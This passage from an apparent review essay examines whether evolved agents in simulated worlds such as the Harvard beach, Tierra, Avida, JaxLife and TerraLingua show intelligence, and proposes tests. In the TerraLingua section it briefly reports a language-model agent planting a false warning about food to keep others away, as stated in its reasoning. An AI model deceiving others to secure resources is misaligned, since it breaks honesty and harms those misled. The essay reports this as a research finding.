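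Researchers could help separate these explanations by using walls to divide a 512 × 512 beach into four strips, each 128 cells wide and running from the far end of the land to the far end of the sea. Agents could not move between strips, but the total shoreline and the depth of the sea would stay the same. If mining evolved in at least one strip as often as it did on an undivided beach, the larger world would mainly be providing more attempts. If the undivided beach did better, or its population lasted longer, contact between regions would matter.

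A beach 2,048 cells long and 128 deep would test the effect of the world's shape, because it has the same area as a 512 × 512 world but four times the shoreline and a shallower sea. Mining should begin sooner there if attempts along the shore matter most, and the population should die out more often if a deep sea protects it.

Researchers could also use the lineage-tracking tools that Wang and colleagues built into DIRT to check whether the miners in a large world descend from one successful ancestor or from several that evolved mining separately. Many separate origins would suggest that the large world works like a collection of small ones. If a single lineage had spread along the whole shore, its descendants would have brought mining to places where agents might never have discovered it themselves.

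## How much intelligence does the evolved behaviour show?

Mining looks purposeful, although nobody trained the agents to make these trips for food. One way to judge how much intelligence these trips take is to look for the shortest set of instructions that would produce them.

### Mining in five lines

At every step, an agent could go down this list and take the first action that applies:

1. If there is water in this cell and you have room for it, drink.
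2. If your water supply is at 55% or less, face the sea and step forward.
3. If you are carrying enough for a child, reproduce.
4. If there is food in this cell and you have room for it, eat.
5. Otherwise, face inland and step forward.

The agent faces the sea by turning until its compass shows the right heading. The last line needs a little randomness, because an agent that moved only inland or seaward would never leave its column of the grid.

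An agent can get back to the sea without knowing how far it has walked if it turns back at a set water level. Suppose a full supply of water lasts for 100 actions. An agent that turns back with 55 left has taken 45 actions since it last drank, so it is at most 45 cells from the sea. It needs two turns and up to 45 steps to get back, which leaves at least 8 actions to spare if other agents block its way. If it stopped to eat, it is closer to the sea and has more to spare.

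Bejjani and colleagues did not compare their evolved agents with a rule like this, so we don't know how closely the networks resemble it. We can't infer this from the networks' size, because thousands of weights can still compute something very simple. The agents may do more than the rule describes, perhaps by foraging differently as they age, or they may do less and turn back at a poorly chosen moment.

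One part of the list, responding to internal readings such as water, energy and age, is hard to do without. Once miners have cleared the ground near the shore, every dry cell there gives the same readings, so only the internal readings change as an agent walks inland across this ground. The agent has to respond to at least one of them to turn back reliably. An agent that moved inland or seaward at random from the first dry cell would get 30 cells inland before returning to the water only about one time in 30, and those walks would take about 300 steps on average.

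Long trips across bare ground are therefore good evidence that miners use information about their own bodies as well as the compass. This use of information helps them survive, which meets half of the working definition of intelligence. It is harder to establish that they do this across varied situations, which the definition also requires.

### Morgan's canon

Psychologists have long argued about when to credit animals with more than simple mechanisms. In 1894, Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed what psychologists now call Morgan's canon, the principle that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick recalls Morgan's case of a dog that opens a latched gate with its nose. The dog may understand the latch, or it may have tried various movements and repeated the one that worked.

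A higher explanation of mining would be that agents know where the food is, plan a trip and remember the way home. The five-line list is a lower explanation, so it is preferable under the canon. A researcher studying an animal would need further experiments to settle the matter, but the design of the Harvard agents' network already rules out the higher explanation.

An agent's network has no memory and never changes, so an agent that finds a rich deposit and leaves to drink can't use the discovery later, and repeated wasted trips to bare ground don't make another less likely. It also can't plan over stored information, for example by comparing two routes. Agents turn back with half their water left because selection removed lineages that turned back too late, not because they foresee running out.

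Fitzpatrick rejects the canon as a general rule, arguing that researchers should withhold judgement when the evidence fits both a simple and a sophisticated explanation, because underestimating an animal's intelligence is also an error. This matters for questions the design leaves open, such as whether agents with vision aim their attacks. The fact that a reflex could explain the data isn't evidence that the agents have that reflex.

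Evolution is another reason for caution. According to Clatterbuck and Sober, Morgan's own argument relied on the assumption that a new mental faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. An agent on the beach that already mines well may have little to gain from subtler behaviour, so selection would do little to produce it. But this reasoning is weaker for Harvard agents than for animals, because animals have to feed a larger brain, while a Harvard agent uses no extra energy for more elaborate computation. Useless complexity could therefore persist by chance.

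Predation may also have a simple explanation. An agent with vision could hunt using two reflexes, attacking when another agent is in the 3 × 3 square ahead, which lies entirely within its 7 × 7 view, and walking towards any food it sees. Since a victim's supplies fall where it stood, the second reflex would lead the attacker to them without any plan connecting the two. Blind agents need even less, because a random attack in a dense crowd often kills.

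### Animals that live by simple rules

A defender of the Harvard work can reply that many animals do well on reflexes. Sandhoppers, small crustaceans that spend the hottest hours of the day in damp sand, face much the same problem as the miners. Ugolini, Hariyama and colleagues (2023), in *The use of polarized light in the zonal orientation of the sandhopper*, explain that sandhoppers return to the damp zone by the shortest route, along the sea-land axis of their home beach. By day they navigate mainly by the sun.

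When Ugolini and colleagues put sandhoppers in a dry bowl under an artificial sky, the animals tended to head in the direction that would lead to the sea on their home beach. In half a centimetre of seawater, according to *Evidence for discrete solar and lunar orientation mechanisms in the beach amphipod*, they quickly head landward. A biologist could summarise this as "if dry, go to sea; if wet, go inland", which is close to the five-line list. The sandhopper's task is harder in one respect, because it has to correct for the sun's movement during the day, whereas the Harvard compass always shows the true heading.

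A simple rule can still be a good one, and mining resembles something that real animals do. But the comparison also suggests that the evolved agents are far from the octopus-like or bird-like behaviour Walsman hopes for.

The researchers don't claim to have evolved advanced intelligence. John calls the results "an early demonstration" and a proof of principle, and reports that the team isn't trying to produce a new way of engineering AI in the near term. Bejjani and colleagues left out memory to simplify the computation and keep the networks small. That is a reasonable way to start, but it means their experiments could not have produced behaviour that depends on memory, however much it would have helped the agents survive.

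### Scoring an agent across many worlds

Legg and Hutter turned their verbal definition of intelligence into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

| Symbol | Meaning | For a miner |
|---|---|---|
| π | The agent, as a rule that chooses each action from everything that has happened so far | Its network, which uses only the present readings |
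| μ | An environment, which determines what the agent observes and what reward it gets | One beach, including the other agents |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 | The beach and infinitely many others |
| V(μ, π) | The total reward that the agent can expect in μ | Undefined until someone chooses a reward |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it | The length of the shortest program for the beach |
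| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence | Unknown |

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one scores higher.

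Performance in one world contributes only one term to this sum. If the shortest description of the Harvard beach takes 1,000 bits, which seems low for a world with flowing water and thousands of neural networks, perfect performance there would add at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score. Simpler environments have nearly all the weight in the sum, and nobody has tested the agents in them.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples suggests that the agents would struggle in some very simple environments. At each step, an agent chooses "up" or "down" and gets a reward if its choice differs from the previous one. The best strategy is to alternate, but a Harvard agent would have no record of its last action. If it chooses "up" with probability p, it alternates with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half. An agent that keeps a record of its last two actions can learn to alternate every time.

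No one can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the formula as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and proposes an approximation. Even with a chosen reward, a Harvard agent's score would depend on its neighbours, because they are part of its environment.

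François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a chosen range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how much the new situations differ from that experience. Chollet rejects a single scale for all possible worlds. He treats skill as the output of this learning process, so he separates the learning system from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen set of abilities for one task.

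A Harvard agent is a skill program. It learns nothing during its life, so on this measure it has no intelligence, however well it mines. The evolving population does acquire skills, but it starts with random networks and needs an enormous amount of experience. If a 256 × 256 beach held 2,000 agents on average and mining began at step 85,000, the agents had taken 170 million actions by then.

Chollet also offers a formula for how far a task goes beyond the training, called its generalisation difficulty:

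GD = H(S | T) / H(S).

T is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and S is the shortest that does well enough in the new situations. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S. Suppose the five-line list takes 200 bits, and the new beach has its sea on the opposite side. If changing the heading takes 10 bits, the difficulty is 10/200, or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person might make that change after one failed trip, but a Harvard agent can't make it, so its descendants would have to evolve it.

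Some researchers measure the complexity of the evolved networks instead, but a network can become more complex without making its agent any better at surviving.

### What the Harvard figures can hide

Most of the Harvard evidence is population averages, which can hide differences between individuals. In the 512 × 512 ocean, attacks made up 1.5% of the actions of agents with vision. That would be the average if every agent attacked about once in 67 steps, but also if a tenth of the agents attacked 15% of the time and the rest never did. The second case would suggest that a separate lineage of hunters had evolved.

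Averages over time can be misleading too. In one run in a 128 × 128 ocean, blind agents appear to have spent 56% of their actions attacking, compared with about 1% in the other three runs. That population died out, and Bejjani and colleagues attribute the figure to a spike in attacks as its numbers fell. Their average weights every step equally, so a step with a handful of agents counts as much as one with hundreds. This one run raises the average for blind agents at that size from about 1% to 15%.

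Most conditions also had only four runs. A behaviour that evolves in only 47% of runs would still appear in all four about one time in twenty. The 192 beach runs largely solve this problem for the compass and world size, but the comparisons of landscapes and of vision still depend on four runs each.

Researchers also cannot repeat a run exactly, which makes turning points hard to study. DIRT can save the whole state of a world at intervals and restart from there. A researcher could restart a run without its first miner to see whether that agent mattered, but the history might have changed even with the miner in place. The researcher would therefore need to compare many restarts with the miner to many without it.

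The researchers also chose the 10% threshold for mining, which is harder to reach in a large world. At 20%, they would have counted mining in only one of the four 512 × 512 beach runs with a compass, instead of all four.

On a beach, the compass also provides much of the solution. *On the Measure of Intelligence* warns that developers can achieve high skill at a known task by building in knowledge about it. The Harvard team didn't build such knowledge into the networks, but they combined a compass with a straight shore, which left much less to evolve.

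### Taking agents out of their world

Moving agents somewhere unfamiliar is a direct way to find out what they can do. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) did this with Avida, a system in which self-copying computer programs evolve. Unlike the Harvard agents, these programs had a rewarded task, because they copied themselves sooner if they followed a path through a grid. Each program had one of four paths, two with only right turns and two with only left turns.

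In one of 50 populations, a program evolved that never stepped off the right-turn paths, even at the end, although it couldn't sense that the path was about to stop. The researchers traced its instructions one at a time and found that it counted its steps and turned back after a certain distance. When they extended a familiar right-turn path, it turned back too soon. On an unfamiliar left-turn path, it went the wrong way at the first corner and stopped without reproducing. Counting steps requires memory, which the Harvard agents lack, yet the strategy was "brittle" in unfamiliar places.

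A researcher could similarly move miners to a beach with the sea on the other side. Those that rely on a fixed heading would walk inland when thirsty and die. This failure would be weak evidence against their intelligence, because agents without vision have no information about where the sea is. A fairer test would keep the sea where it was and change the width of the land or the position of the food. If the miners still did well, they would be using information in situations they had not evolved in. Agents with vision could face the harder test with the sea moved, since they can see water up to three cells away.

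Disabling a sense in evolved agents would show how they use it. Bejjani and colleagues compared populations that evolved with and without a compass. Their comparison shows that a compass helps mining to evolve, but not how miners use it on each trip. In a similar test on sandhoppers, recounted by Ugolini and colleagues, researchers used a mirror to shift the apparent position of the sun, and the animals changed direction by a corresponding angle.

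The equivalent for miners would be to rotate their compass readings by a quarter turn. If thirsty miners then walk along the shore, the compass is steering them. This is better than setting all the compass inputs to zero, because the networks never received all zeros during evolution and might fail only because the input is unfamiliar. Researchers could also fix the water reading at "full". If a miner then walks inland until it dies, this shows that low water normally makes it turn back. If it still returns, it must be responding to something else, such as its energy.

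Testing agents one at a time would avoid the problem of averages, and the tools in Wang and colleagues' DIRT can run many such trials at once. Ugolini and colleagues' experiment with sandhoppers is a useful model. They released each animal only once, noted its direction after two minutes, and ran a control in which they replaced a single filter in the artificial sky.

A researcher could also take 1,000 agents from one beach and start each alone at the shore, with food 20 cells inland. If nearly all return with food, mining is widespread in the population, but if only a tenth do, a minority has been clearing the land. To test for predation, the researcher could place a motionless target inside an agent's attack square and then just outside it. An agent that attacks more often when the target is inside the square is aiming, and one that then walks over and eats what the target drops is hunting.

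A researcher could also make agents that follow the five-line list compete with the evolved miners on the same beach, after tuning the rule's turning point to give it a fair chance. If the rule-followers take over, evolution has probably found nothing better than the list. If the evolved miners win, their networks do something useful that the list leaves out, though it may only be better-timed reproduction. A win on a range of unfamiliar maps would be stronger evidence of intelligence, because a well-timed birth on the home beach would no longer be enough to explain it.

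## What have other simulated ecologies produced?

The Harvard results come from one simulator, so they could depend on details of its design, such as biomass that stays where an agent dies. Researchers have been building similar worlds since about 1990, with very different inhabitants and rules. If a behaviour evolves in several of them, it is more likely to come from the pressure to survive than from one team's choices.

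### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, one of the earliest such worlds. It is a simulated computer whose inhabitants are short programs that copy themselves and are given no task. The computer's memory, which holds 60,000 instructions, serves as living space in place of a landscape, and processor time serves as energy. Each program gets a slice of that time in turn and uses it to copy itself into free memory. Once the memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make many errors. Mutations come from copying mistakes and random changes in memory.

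Ray started with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. About 375 copies soon filled the memory, and parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions the system executed.

Ray traced how one of them arose. The original program finds its own parts by searching for patterns of ones and zeros. The pattern 1100 marks the start of its copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the program. One mutation can turn the first pattern into the second. The program then finds an end marker in the middle of its code, calculates its length as 45 instructions, and produces a child without a copying routine. This child can't reproduce alone. But Tierra prevents programs only from overwriting one another's code and still lets them run it, so the child can use the copying routine of a complete program nearby.

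Other programs then evolved resistance to parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could evade it. "Hyper-parasites" also evolved. When a parasite borrowed a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left communities of close relatives. Some of these programs evolved to reproduce only in groups, and cheaters then invaded the groups.

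Ray tested some of these relationships by putting chosen programs together. The 45-instruction parasite could live alongside the original program indefinitely, but it soon died out when put with two resistant programs.

Nobody designed these roles, so Tierra supports the idea that competitors keep creating new problems for one another. It is weaker evidence of growing intelligence, because the first parasite evolved by losing nearly half its ancestor's code and finds a host through a search that the system runs for every program.

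### Why Avida's programs needed simpler rewards

Ray argued that a designer who fixes the scoring prevents organisms from inventing "their own fitness functions". The physicist Christoph Adami, quoted in *Digital Evolution*, calls Tierra "a proof of concept" but wanted a system for experiments, like a laboratory culture of bacteria. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. Avida, the system in which programs evolved to follow a path by counting steps, gives the designer more control than Tierra does. Researchers can give programs extra processor time for completing computational tasks, so that they reproduce faster.

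*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used these rewards to study how a complicated ability evolves. The ability was EQU, a logic function that compares two strings of ones and zeros and outputs a 1 wherever they match. For example, 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NANDs in the right arrangement, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

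Each population had 3,600 programs, which at first could copy themselves but perform no logic functions. Performing EQU made a program run 32 times as fast, and eight simpler functions made it run 2 to 16 times as fast. With all nine rewards in place, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers removed the rewards for one or two simpler functions, EQU evolved in 124 of 360. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations produced more distinct programs on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million).

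One lineage shows why rewards for simpler functions mattered. Its first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. A single mutation completed EQU because the other necessary instructions were already in place, and 22 of the 35 were also needed for simpler functions.

This result is evidence against relying on survival alone. Suppose an ability requires five mutations, each occurring once in 1,000 births. If each mutation is useful by itself, selection can spread one before the next arrives, so the total wait is about 5,000 births, plus the time each mutation takes to spread. If the mutations are useful only together and must all occur in the same birth, the average wait is 1,000⁵ births, or a million billion. In practice, incomplete sets can persist by chance, which shortens the wait, but selection doesn't preserve them.

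Lenski and colleagues made the intermediate steps useful by rewarding them. In a world where survival is the only reward, intermediate steps are useful only if the rules happen to make them help agents survive. On the Harvard beach, for example, an agent that learns only the outward half of a mining trip dies.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck", and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. They also found that not every step has to be an improvement. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. In one of these, the mutation had cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half.

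### Opponents that never forget

A later Avida experiment suggests that opponents can partly replace those rewards. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, rewarded programs no more for hard functions than for easy ones. They added parasites to half of the populations. A parasite could infect a host only if the two shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

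The parasites often kept the ability to perform four or five functions, including ones that most hosts had already given up. This memory of earlier hosts evolved in the parasite population without anyone building it in. It kept hosts from escaping by switching back and forth between two easy functions, because a host that returned to an old function would meet parasites that could still infect it. To escape, a host needed a function that few parasites had matched, which usually meant a harder one.

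Zaman and colleagues also tested whether the parasites had to respond to the hosts. In one new set of runs, the hosts faced a fixed mix of parasites copied from the halfway point of the original runs. In another, the researchers replayed the parasite changes recorded in the original runs, so the parasites varied over time but did not react to the current hosts. In both sets, the hosts evolved harder functions than hosts without parasites did, but easier ones than hosts whose parasites evolved along with them.

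These controls are strong evidence that competition can drive complexity, but they don't show that it can in every world, because the researchers had made each of the nine functions a way to obtain resources. The hosts needed a series of harder functions that provided resources, even if the harder ones didn't provide more.

### Foragers that leave food uneaten

The programs in Tierra and Avida have no bodies to control. The simulated worlds Polyworld and Geb used evolving neural networks to control animals, and graphics processors now let researchers run such populations for much longer. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) ran a 400 × 200 grid world for a million steps without resetting the food or the population. They describe thousands of agents, although their settings limit the population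 to 1,000.

Each agent sees the 15 × 15 cells around it. Its network has only 2,445 weights but includes a small memory. An agent reproduces automatically once its energy has stayed above a threshold for 140 steps. It is born with 3 units of energy and loses 0.025 per step, so an agent that never eats runs out after 120 steps and can't reproduce. Food grows back mainly next to other food, so agents can ruin a patch by eating all of it.

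At first there was plenty of food, and agents that travelled in nearly straight lines did well. As food became scarce, after about step 200,000, a second kind of agent became more common. These agents stayed beside a patch and often left food uneaten, which allowed the food to spread. The two kinds then coexisted.

That history comes from a single run. Three of the five runs collapsed, even though the researchers had tuned the settings to prevent this. In another run, which they analysed separately, nearly all the agents were travellers. They suggest that the agents there had destroyed the large patches that the slower strategy depends on.

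Hamon and colleagues then removed 50 evolved agents from their world and tested each one alone, with different amounts of food. They divided time into periods of 20 steps and counted how often an agent that could see food ate some. Nine agents ate significantly less often when food was plentiful. At the study's 5% significance threshold, chance would account for at most two or three. However, the nine came from one population, so they may have inherited the habit from a common ancestor rather than evolving it separately.

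Hamon and colleagues conclude that such agents adapt within their lifetimes, which would be an advance on the Harvard agents. But the agents can see how much food surrounds them, so even without memory they could eat less when they see a lot of it. The researchers leave the contribution of memory to future work. Testing a version without memory would help to settle whether the agents adapt within their lifetimes, especially if both versions were also tested in a world where past and present food supplies differ.

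### Parents that feed their young

A related team, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), used a similar method to study behaviour that harms the individual performing it. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* describes a 100 × 100 world of up to 2,500 agents, which have an action that transfers 20 units of energy to an adjacent agent. The agents have no memory, but they see the 11 × 11 cells around them, including which agents are infants and which are their own offspring.

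Giving away food lowers an agent's own chances, but it can still spread the agent's weights. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition as

rb > c,

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the giver, and r measures how closely they are related. Suppose a meal gives an infant an average of 0.5 extra descendants and costs its parent 0.3. Between a parent and its nearly identical copy, r is close to 1, so feeding spreads. If r were 0.5, the left side would be 0.25 and feeding would not spread.

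The researchers could not set b directly, so they made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from food, or by making their attempts to eat or to move sometimes fail. They ran 20 simulations at each setting. Parents fed others more, and favoured their own offspring more strongly, in runs where fed infants outlived unfed ones by a wider margin. This benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding, so most of the variation had other sources.

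An agent might feed its offspring simply because they are usually in front of it. To measure selectivity, Taylor-Davies and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of encounters that were with offspring from the share of feedings that went to offspring. If 80% of feedings went to offspring and 70% of encounters were with offspring, selectivity would be 0.1.

They then repeated the experiments with one feature removed. The links between the benefit of being fed and both measures weakened when agents could no longer recognise their offspring, and weakened considerably more when newborns appeared at random places instead of beside their parents. Being born nearby therefore mattered more than recognition, and an agent that fed any infant in front of it would often help a relative.

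This world provides the clearest test of why a behaviour evolved among the survival-only worlds with neural networks described here. The behaviour may be very simple, because Taylor-Davies and colleagues supplied the feeding action and the labels for infants and offspring, so evolution only had to link the labels to the action.

### How strong is the evidence for farming and tools in JaxLife?

In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) aimed much higher, hoping that agents would eventually develop culture, language and mathematics. They left out detailed physics and bodies because they assumed that agents can evolve advanced reasoning without first evolving basic movement and perception. The agents have memory, exchange messages and can make land more fertile. They can also program robots, which use no energy and take several actions for every one an agent takes.

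The researchers proved that a suitable arrangement of robots could carry out any computation in an infinitely large world, but they designed that arrangement by hand rather than evolving it. They observed their agents' behaviour in a simulation of 128 agents and 32 robots that ran for 65,536 steps.

The JaxLife paper identifies farming from pictures of the land. At one stage, diagonal stripes of fertile ground appeared, agents travelled along them, and energy use rose sharply. Later the stripes collapsed and energy use fell. The pictures are good evidence that the agents changed their food supply, but they don't show that the agents planned it. An agent can perform all its actions at once, so a network that always moved both sideways and upwards, ate, and enriched the soil would leave a fertile diagonal stripe behind it.

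The evidence for tool use is that robots moved along the same stripes and, on average, strongly enriched the land during the same period, which suggests that they helped maintain the stripes. To show that agents used the robots as tools, the researchers would also need evidence that the agents' messages made the robots do this and that agents fared worse without them. A run with robots that ignored messages would test both.

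The researchers measured communication by saliency, which is how much an agent's actions would change if the messages it received changed slightly. Saliency rose gradually during most runs. Random mutation may enlarge a network's weights and make it more sensitive to every input. But saliency stayed near zero with 256 agents, so mutation alone probably doesn't explain the rise. A message can also affect an agent without carrying useful information. Communication is therefore the least certain of the three behaviours. The researchers could test it by cutting off the messages and seeing whether agents gathered less energy, which is close to an experiment they suggest for future work.

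Lu and colleagues also varied the number of agents from 32 to 256 to test the effect of more computing power. With too few agents, they saw no meaningful patterns in the land, and the smallest population did not quickly learn to eat almost constantly. Large-scale patterns appeared as the number grew. But with 256 agents, the land became less fertile over time, and energy use rose and then crashed as the agents exhausted their main food source. More computing power changed the results but did not steadily make them more complex. They add that results can "vary wildly" with the starting conditions, so one run at each size could easily mislead.

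### Agents that start out intelligent

Language models are a quick way to fill such a world with capable agents. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a 50 × 50 grid that starts with 20 agents. Food is scarce in the main version, and no agent lives longer than 100 steps. At each step, a language model receives a description of each agent's surroundings and selects that agent's action. Agents can also leave written notes, called artifacts, that others can read and edit after the writer dies.

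The notes included food maps, plans for sharing energy, and orders that other agents answered with manifestos for independence. One agent wrote a false warning about poor food in the south and stated in its recorded reasoning that it wanted to keep others away.

This behaviour is far more sophisticated than mining, but the simulation doesn't test whether survival produces intelligence. At step 0, before any agent had died or reproduced, agents were already greeting one another in English and offering to cooperate. Their abilities came from the training of the language model they all share, which has about 32 billion weights. A child inherits only its parent's personality traits, such as agreeableness and dominance, with random changes. Selection could make the population more or less agreeable, but the model stays the same throughout the run. The paper links the agents' strong tendency to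 cooperate with the way developers train such models.

We can learn more from the experiment about how a scarce world affects agents that are already capable. In one version, agents could write notes but not read them. They shared less and attacked more, yet their populations lasted longer, averaging 2,251 steps compared with 1,671 in the main version. In two other versions, which differed only in food supply, agents had a record of their previous 20 steps. Populations lasted an average of 755 steps when food was scarce and 419 when it was plentiful. Each version had only five runs, but the results suggest that neither shared knowledge nor plentiful food guarantees survival.

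### Replacing the grid with physics

Tensen, Regan and colleagues (2026) return to simple creatures in *Microcosmos* and try to make their world more realistic. They argue that artificial life has been held back because simulations are either disconnected from the physical principles behind life or too slow for large-scale evolution. They also argue that abstract worlds such as Tierra and Avida limit the behaviour that can come from having a body. An agent in the Harvard world moves when its network selects "step forward", so its lineage never has to evolve a way to move.

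Creatures in Microcosmos are flexible chains in a two-dimensional fluid. They swim by bending and stretching, and the simulated physics determines which movements propel them. In a very thick fluid, a stroke that reverses itself doesn't move a creature forward. The researchers confirmed this with a hand-designed ray, which stopped advancing as the fluid thickened, while a creature with hair-like paddles that moved differently on each half of the stroke kept going.

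Lu and colleagues, who made JaxLife, think that agents can skip the evolution of movement and go straight to reasoning, whereas Tensen and colleagues expect physical detail to make richer evolution possible. Physics might help provide useful intermediate steps, since a slightly better swimming stroke takes a creature slightly further. But in a world that is hard to move through, evolution could also end up mostly improving swimming rather than reasoning.

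Microcosmos can't yet settle this. Its evolutionary experiments score creatures, mainly by how far they swim and in one case also by how much energy they collect. Tensen and colleagues leave interaction between creatures to future work, and they expect it to require some form of birth and death. They have shown that their simulator can handle up to 500,000 particles, with running time proportional to the number of particles.

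### What recurs and what does not

The table compares these worlds with the Harvard one.

| World | Size | Population | Senses | Is a task rewarded? | What evolved | Main control or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | 60,000 instructions | About 375 at first | Patterns in nearby code | No | Parasites, resistance, cheaters | Chosen programs placed together |
| Avida (2003) | 3,600 cells | 3,600 | Input numbers | Yes | EQU in 23 of 50 populations | Simpler functions left unrewarded |
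| Hamon and colleagues | 400 × 200 | Up to 1,000 | 15 × 15 vision | No | Two ways of foraging | Agents tested alone |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | 100 × 100 | Up to 2,500 | 11 × 11 vision, with offspring marked | No | Feeding of offspring | No recognition, or random birthplaces |
| JaxLife | Grid of terrain | 32 to 256 | Nearby land, agents, robots and messages | No | Fertile stripes, possible tool use and communication | Different numbers of agents |
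| *TerraLingua* | 50 × 50 | 20 at first | Written description of nearby cells | No | Personality traits only | Unreadable notes |
| Microcosmos | Two-dimensional fluid | No breeding population yet | Energy at each point of the body, in one experiment | Yes | Swimming styles | Fluids of different thickness |
| Harvard | Up to 1024 × 1024 | Over 60,000 | Body, own cell, compass, 7 × 7 vision | No | Mining, foraging by sight, attacks | No compass or no vision |

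In the Harvard world, JaxLife and the world of Hamon and colleagues, agents that started with random networks evolved to feed themselves without a reward. In all three, the agents also damaged their own food supply, and some populations then shrank or died out. Exploiting others is common too. Parasites emerged in Tierra without its designer supplying parasitism, and the Harvard agents attacked others using an action their designers had supplied.

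Another recurring cause may be that relatives live close together. Tierra's programs began to reproduce in groups once their neighbours were close relatives. Hamon and colleagues suspect that agents spare food partly because their offspring will inherit the patch. Only Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested such an effect, by separating newborns from their parents.

Not all the systems in the table are independent. Avida grew out of Tierra, and Taylor-Davies and colleagues built on the method of Hamon and colleagues, with two researchers belonging to both teams. A result repeated many times in one simulator may also still depend on that simulator's rules, and finding it in another simulator is a better test of this. Mining evolved in dozens of runs of the Harvard simulator and parental feeding in many runs of a different one, but each result comes from a single simulator.

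The more elaborate behaviours have even less support. Of the worlds in the table that began without trained agents, only JaxLife produced anything like farming with tools, and its fertile stripes did not last. The lasting mix of travellers and patient foragers appeared in only one of Hamon and colleagues' five runs. No neural-network world produced a close match to Tierra's full sequence from parasites to cheaters. In those worlds, agents can't run or rewrite one another's networks.

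## Does selection keep making agents more complex?

Most of the studies so far record when a behaviour first appeared, not whether agents kept improving. To look for continued improvement, researchers need a quantity they can measure in every generation, and many have chosen complexity. They also need to know how much complexity would rise without selection.

### How complexity can rise by chance

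Suppose many lineages start with a complexity of 1, the lowest possible. In every generation, each lineage moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, except that a lineage at 1 stays there instead of moving down. The average rises to 2 after three generations and to about 8.5 after 100. It rises even though nothing favours complexity, because lineages cannot go below 1.

The biologist Daniel McShea calls this a passive trend. A driven trend comes from a bias that applies across the lineages, such as selection favouring the more complex ones. If 60% of the moves went up, the average would reach about 23 after 100 generations. An observer could not tell a weak driven trend from a passive one by a rising average alone, and biologists have argued for decades about which kind the fossil record shows.

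### Replaying births and deaths in Polyworld

*Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2011) separated the two kinds of trend in Polyworld, a simulated ecology in which agents move freely over a flat surface instead of from cell to cell. Agents see the scene in front of them as a row of coloured pixels and can move, turn, eat, attack and mate. Two agents in the same place have a child if both choose to mate at the same time.

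Polyworld networks can grow, unlike the Harvard ones. An agent's genome specifies how many groups of neurons it has, how densely they connect and how fast the connections change during its life. The largest possible network has 217 neurons. In these experiments neurons used no energy, so an agent with a bigger network did not need more energy to run it.

The founders bred too slowly to maintain their population, and their networks were nearly the smallest possible. Their descendants' complexity had little room to fall and could rise by chance alone, so the researchers built a null model, a comparison run without selection. They first ran the world normally and recorded the time of every birth and death. Then they restarted it from the same conditions and blocked natural births and deaths. At the time of each recorded birth, the program bred two agents picked at random, and at the time of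 each recorded death, it killed a random agent.

The two runs therefore have the same population at every step and about the same amount of mutation. Agents in the replay still look around, move and eat, but nothing they do affects how long they live or how many children they have.

### Measuring the complexity of a working network

Yaeger and colleagues recorded the activity of each agent's neurons throughout its life and calculated

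C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ).

X is the set of neurons. H(X) is its entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the neurons' joint activity is. H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains about neuron i when the activity of all the others is known. Subtracting these leftovers leaves the part of the activity that neurons share with one another. A few tiny networks show how this works, if each neuron is either on or off and is on half the time:

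| Network | H(X) | Uncertainty left in each neuron | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent neurons | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two neurons that are always equal | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Three neurons that are always equal | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two independent neurons, and a third that is on when exactly one of them is on | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

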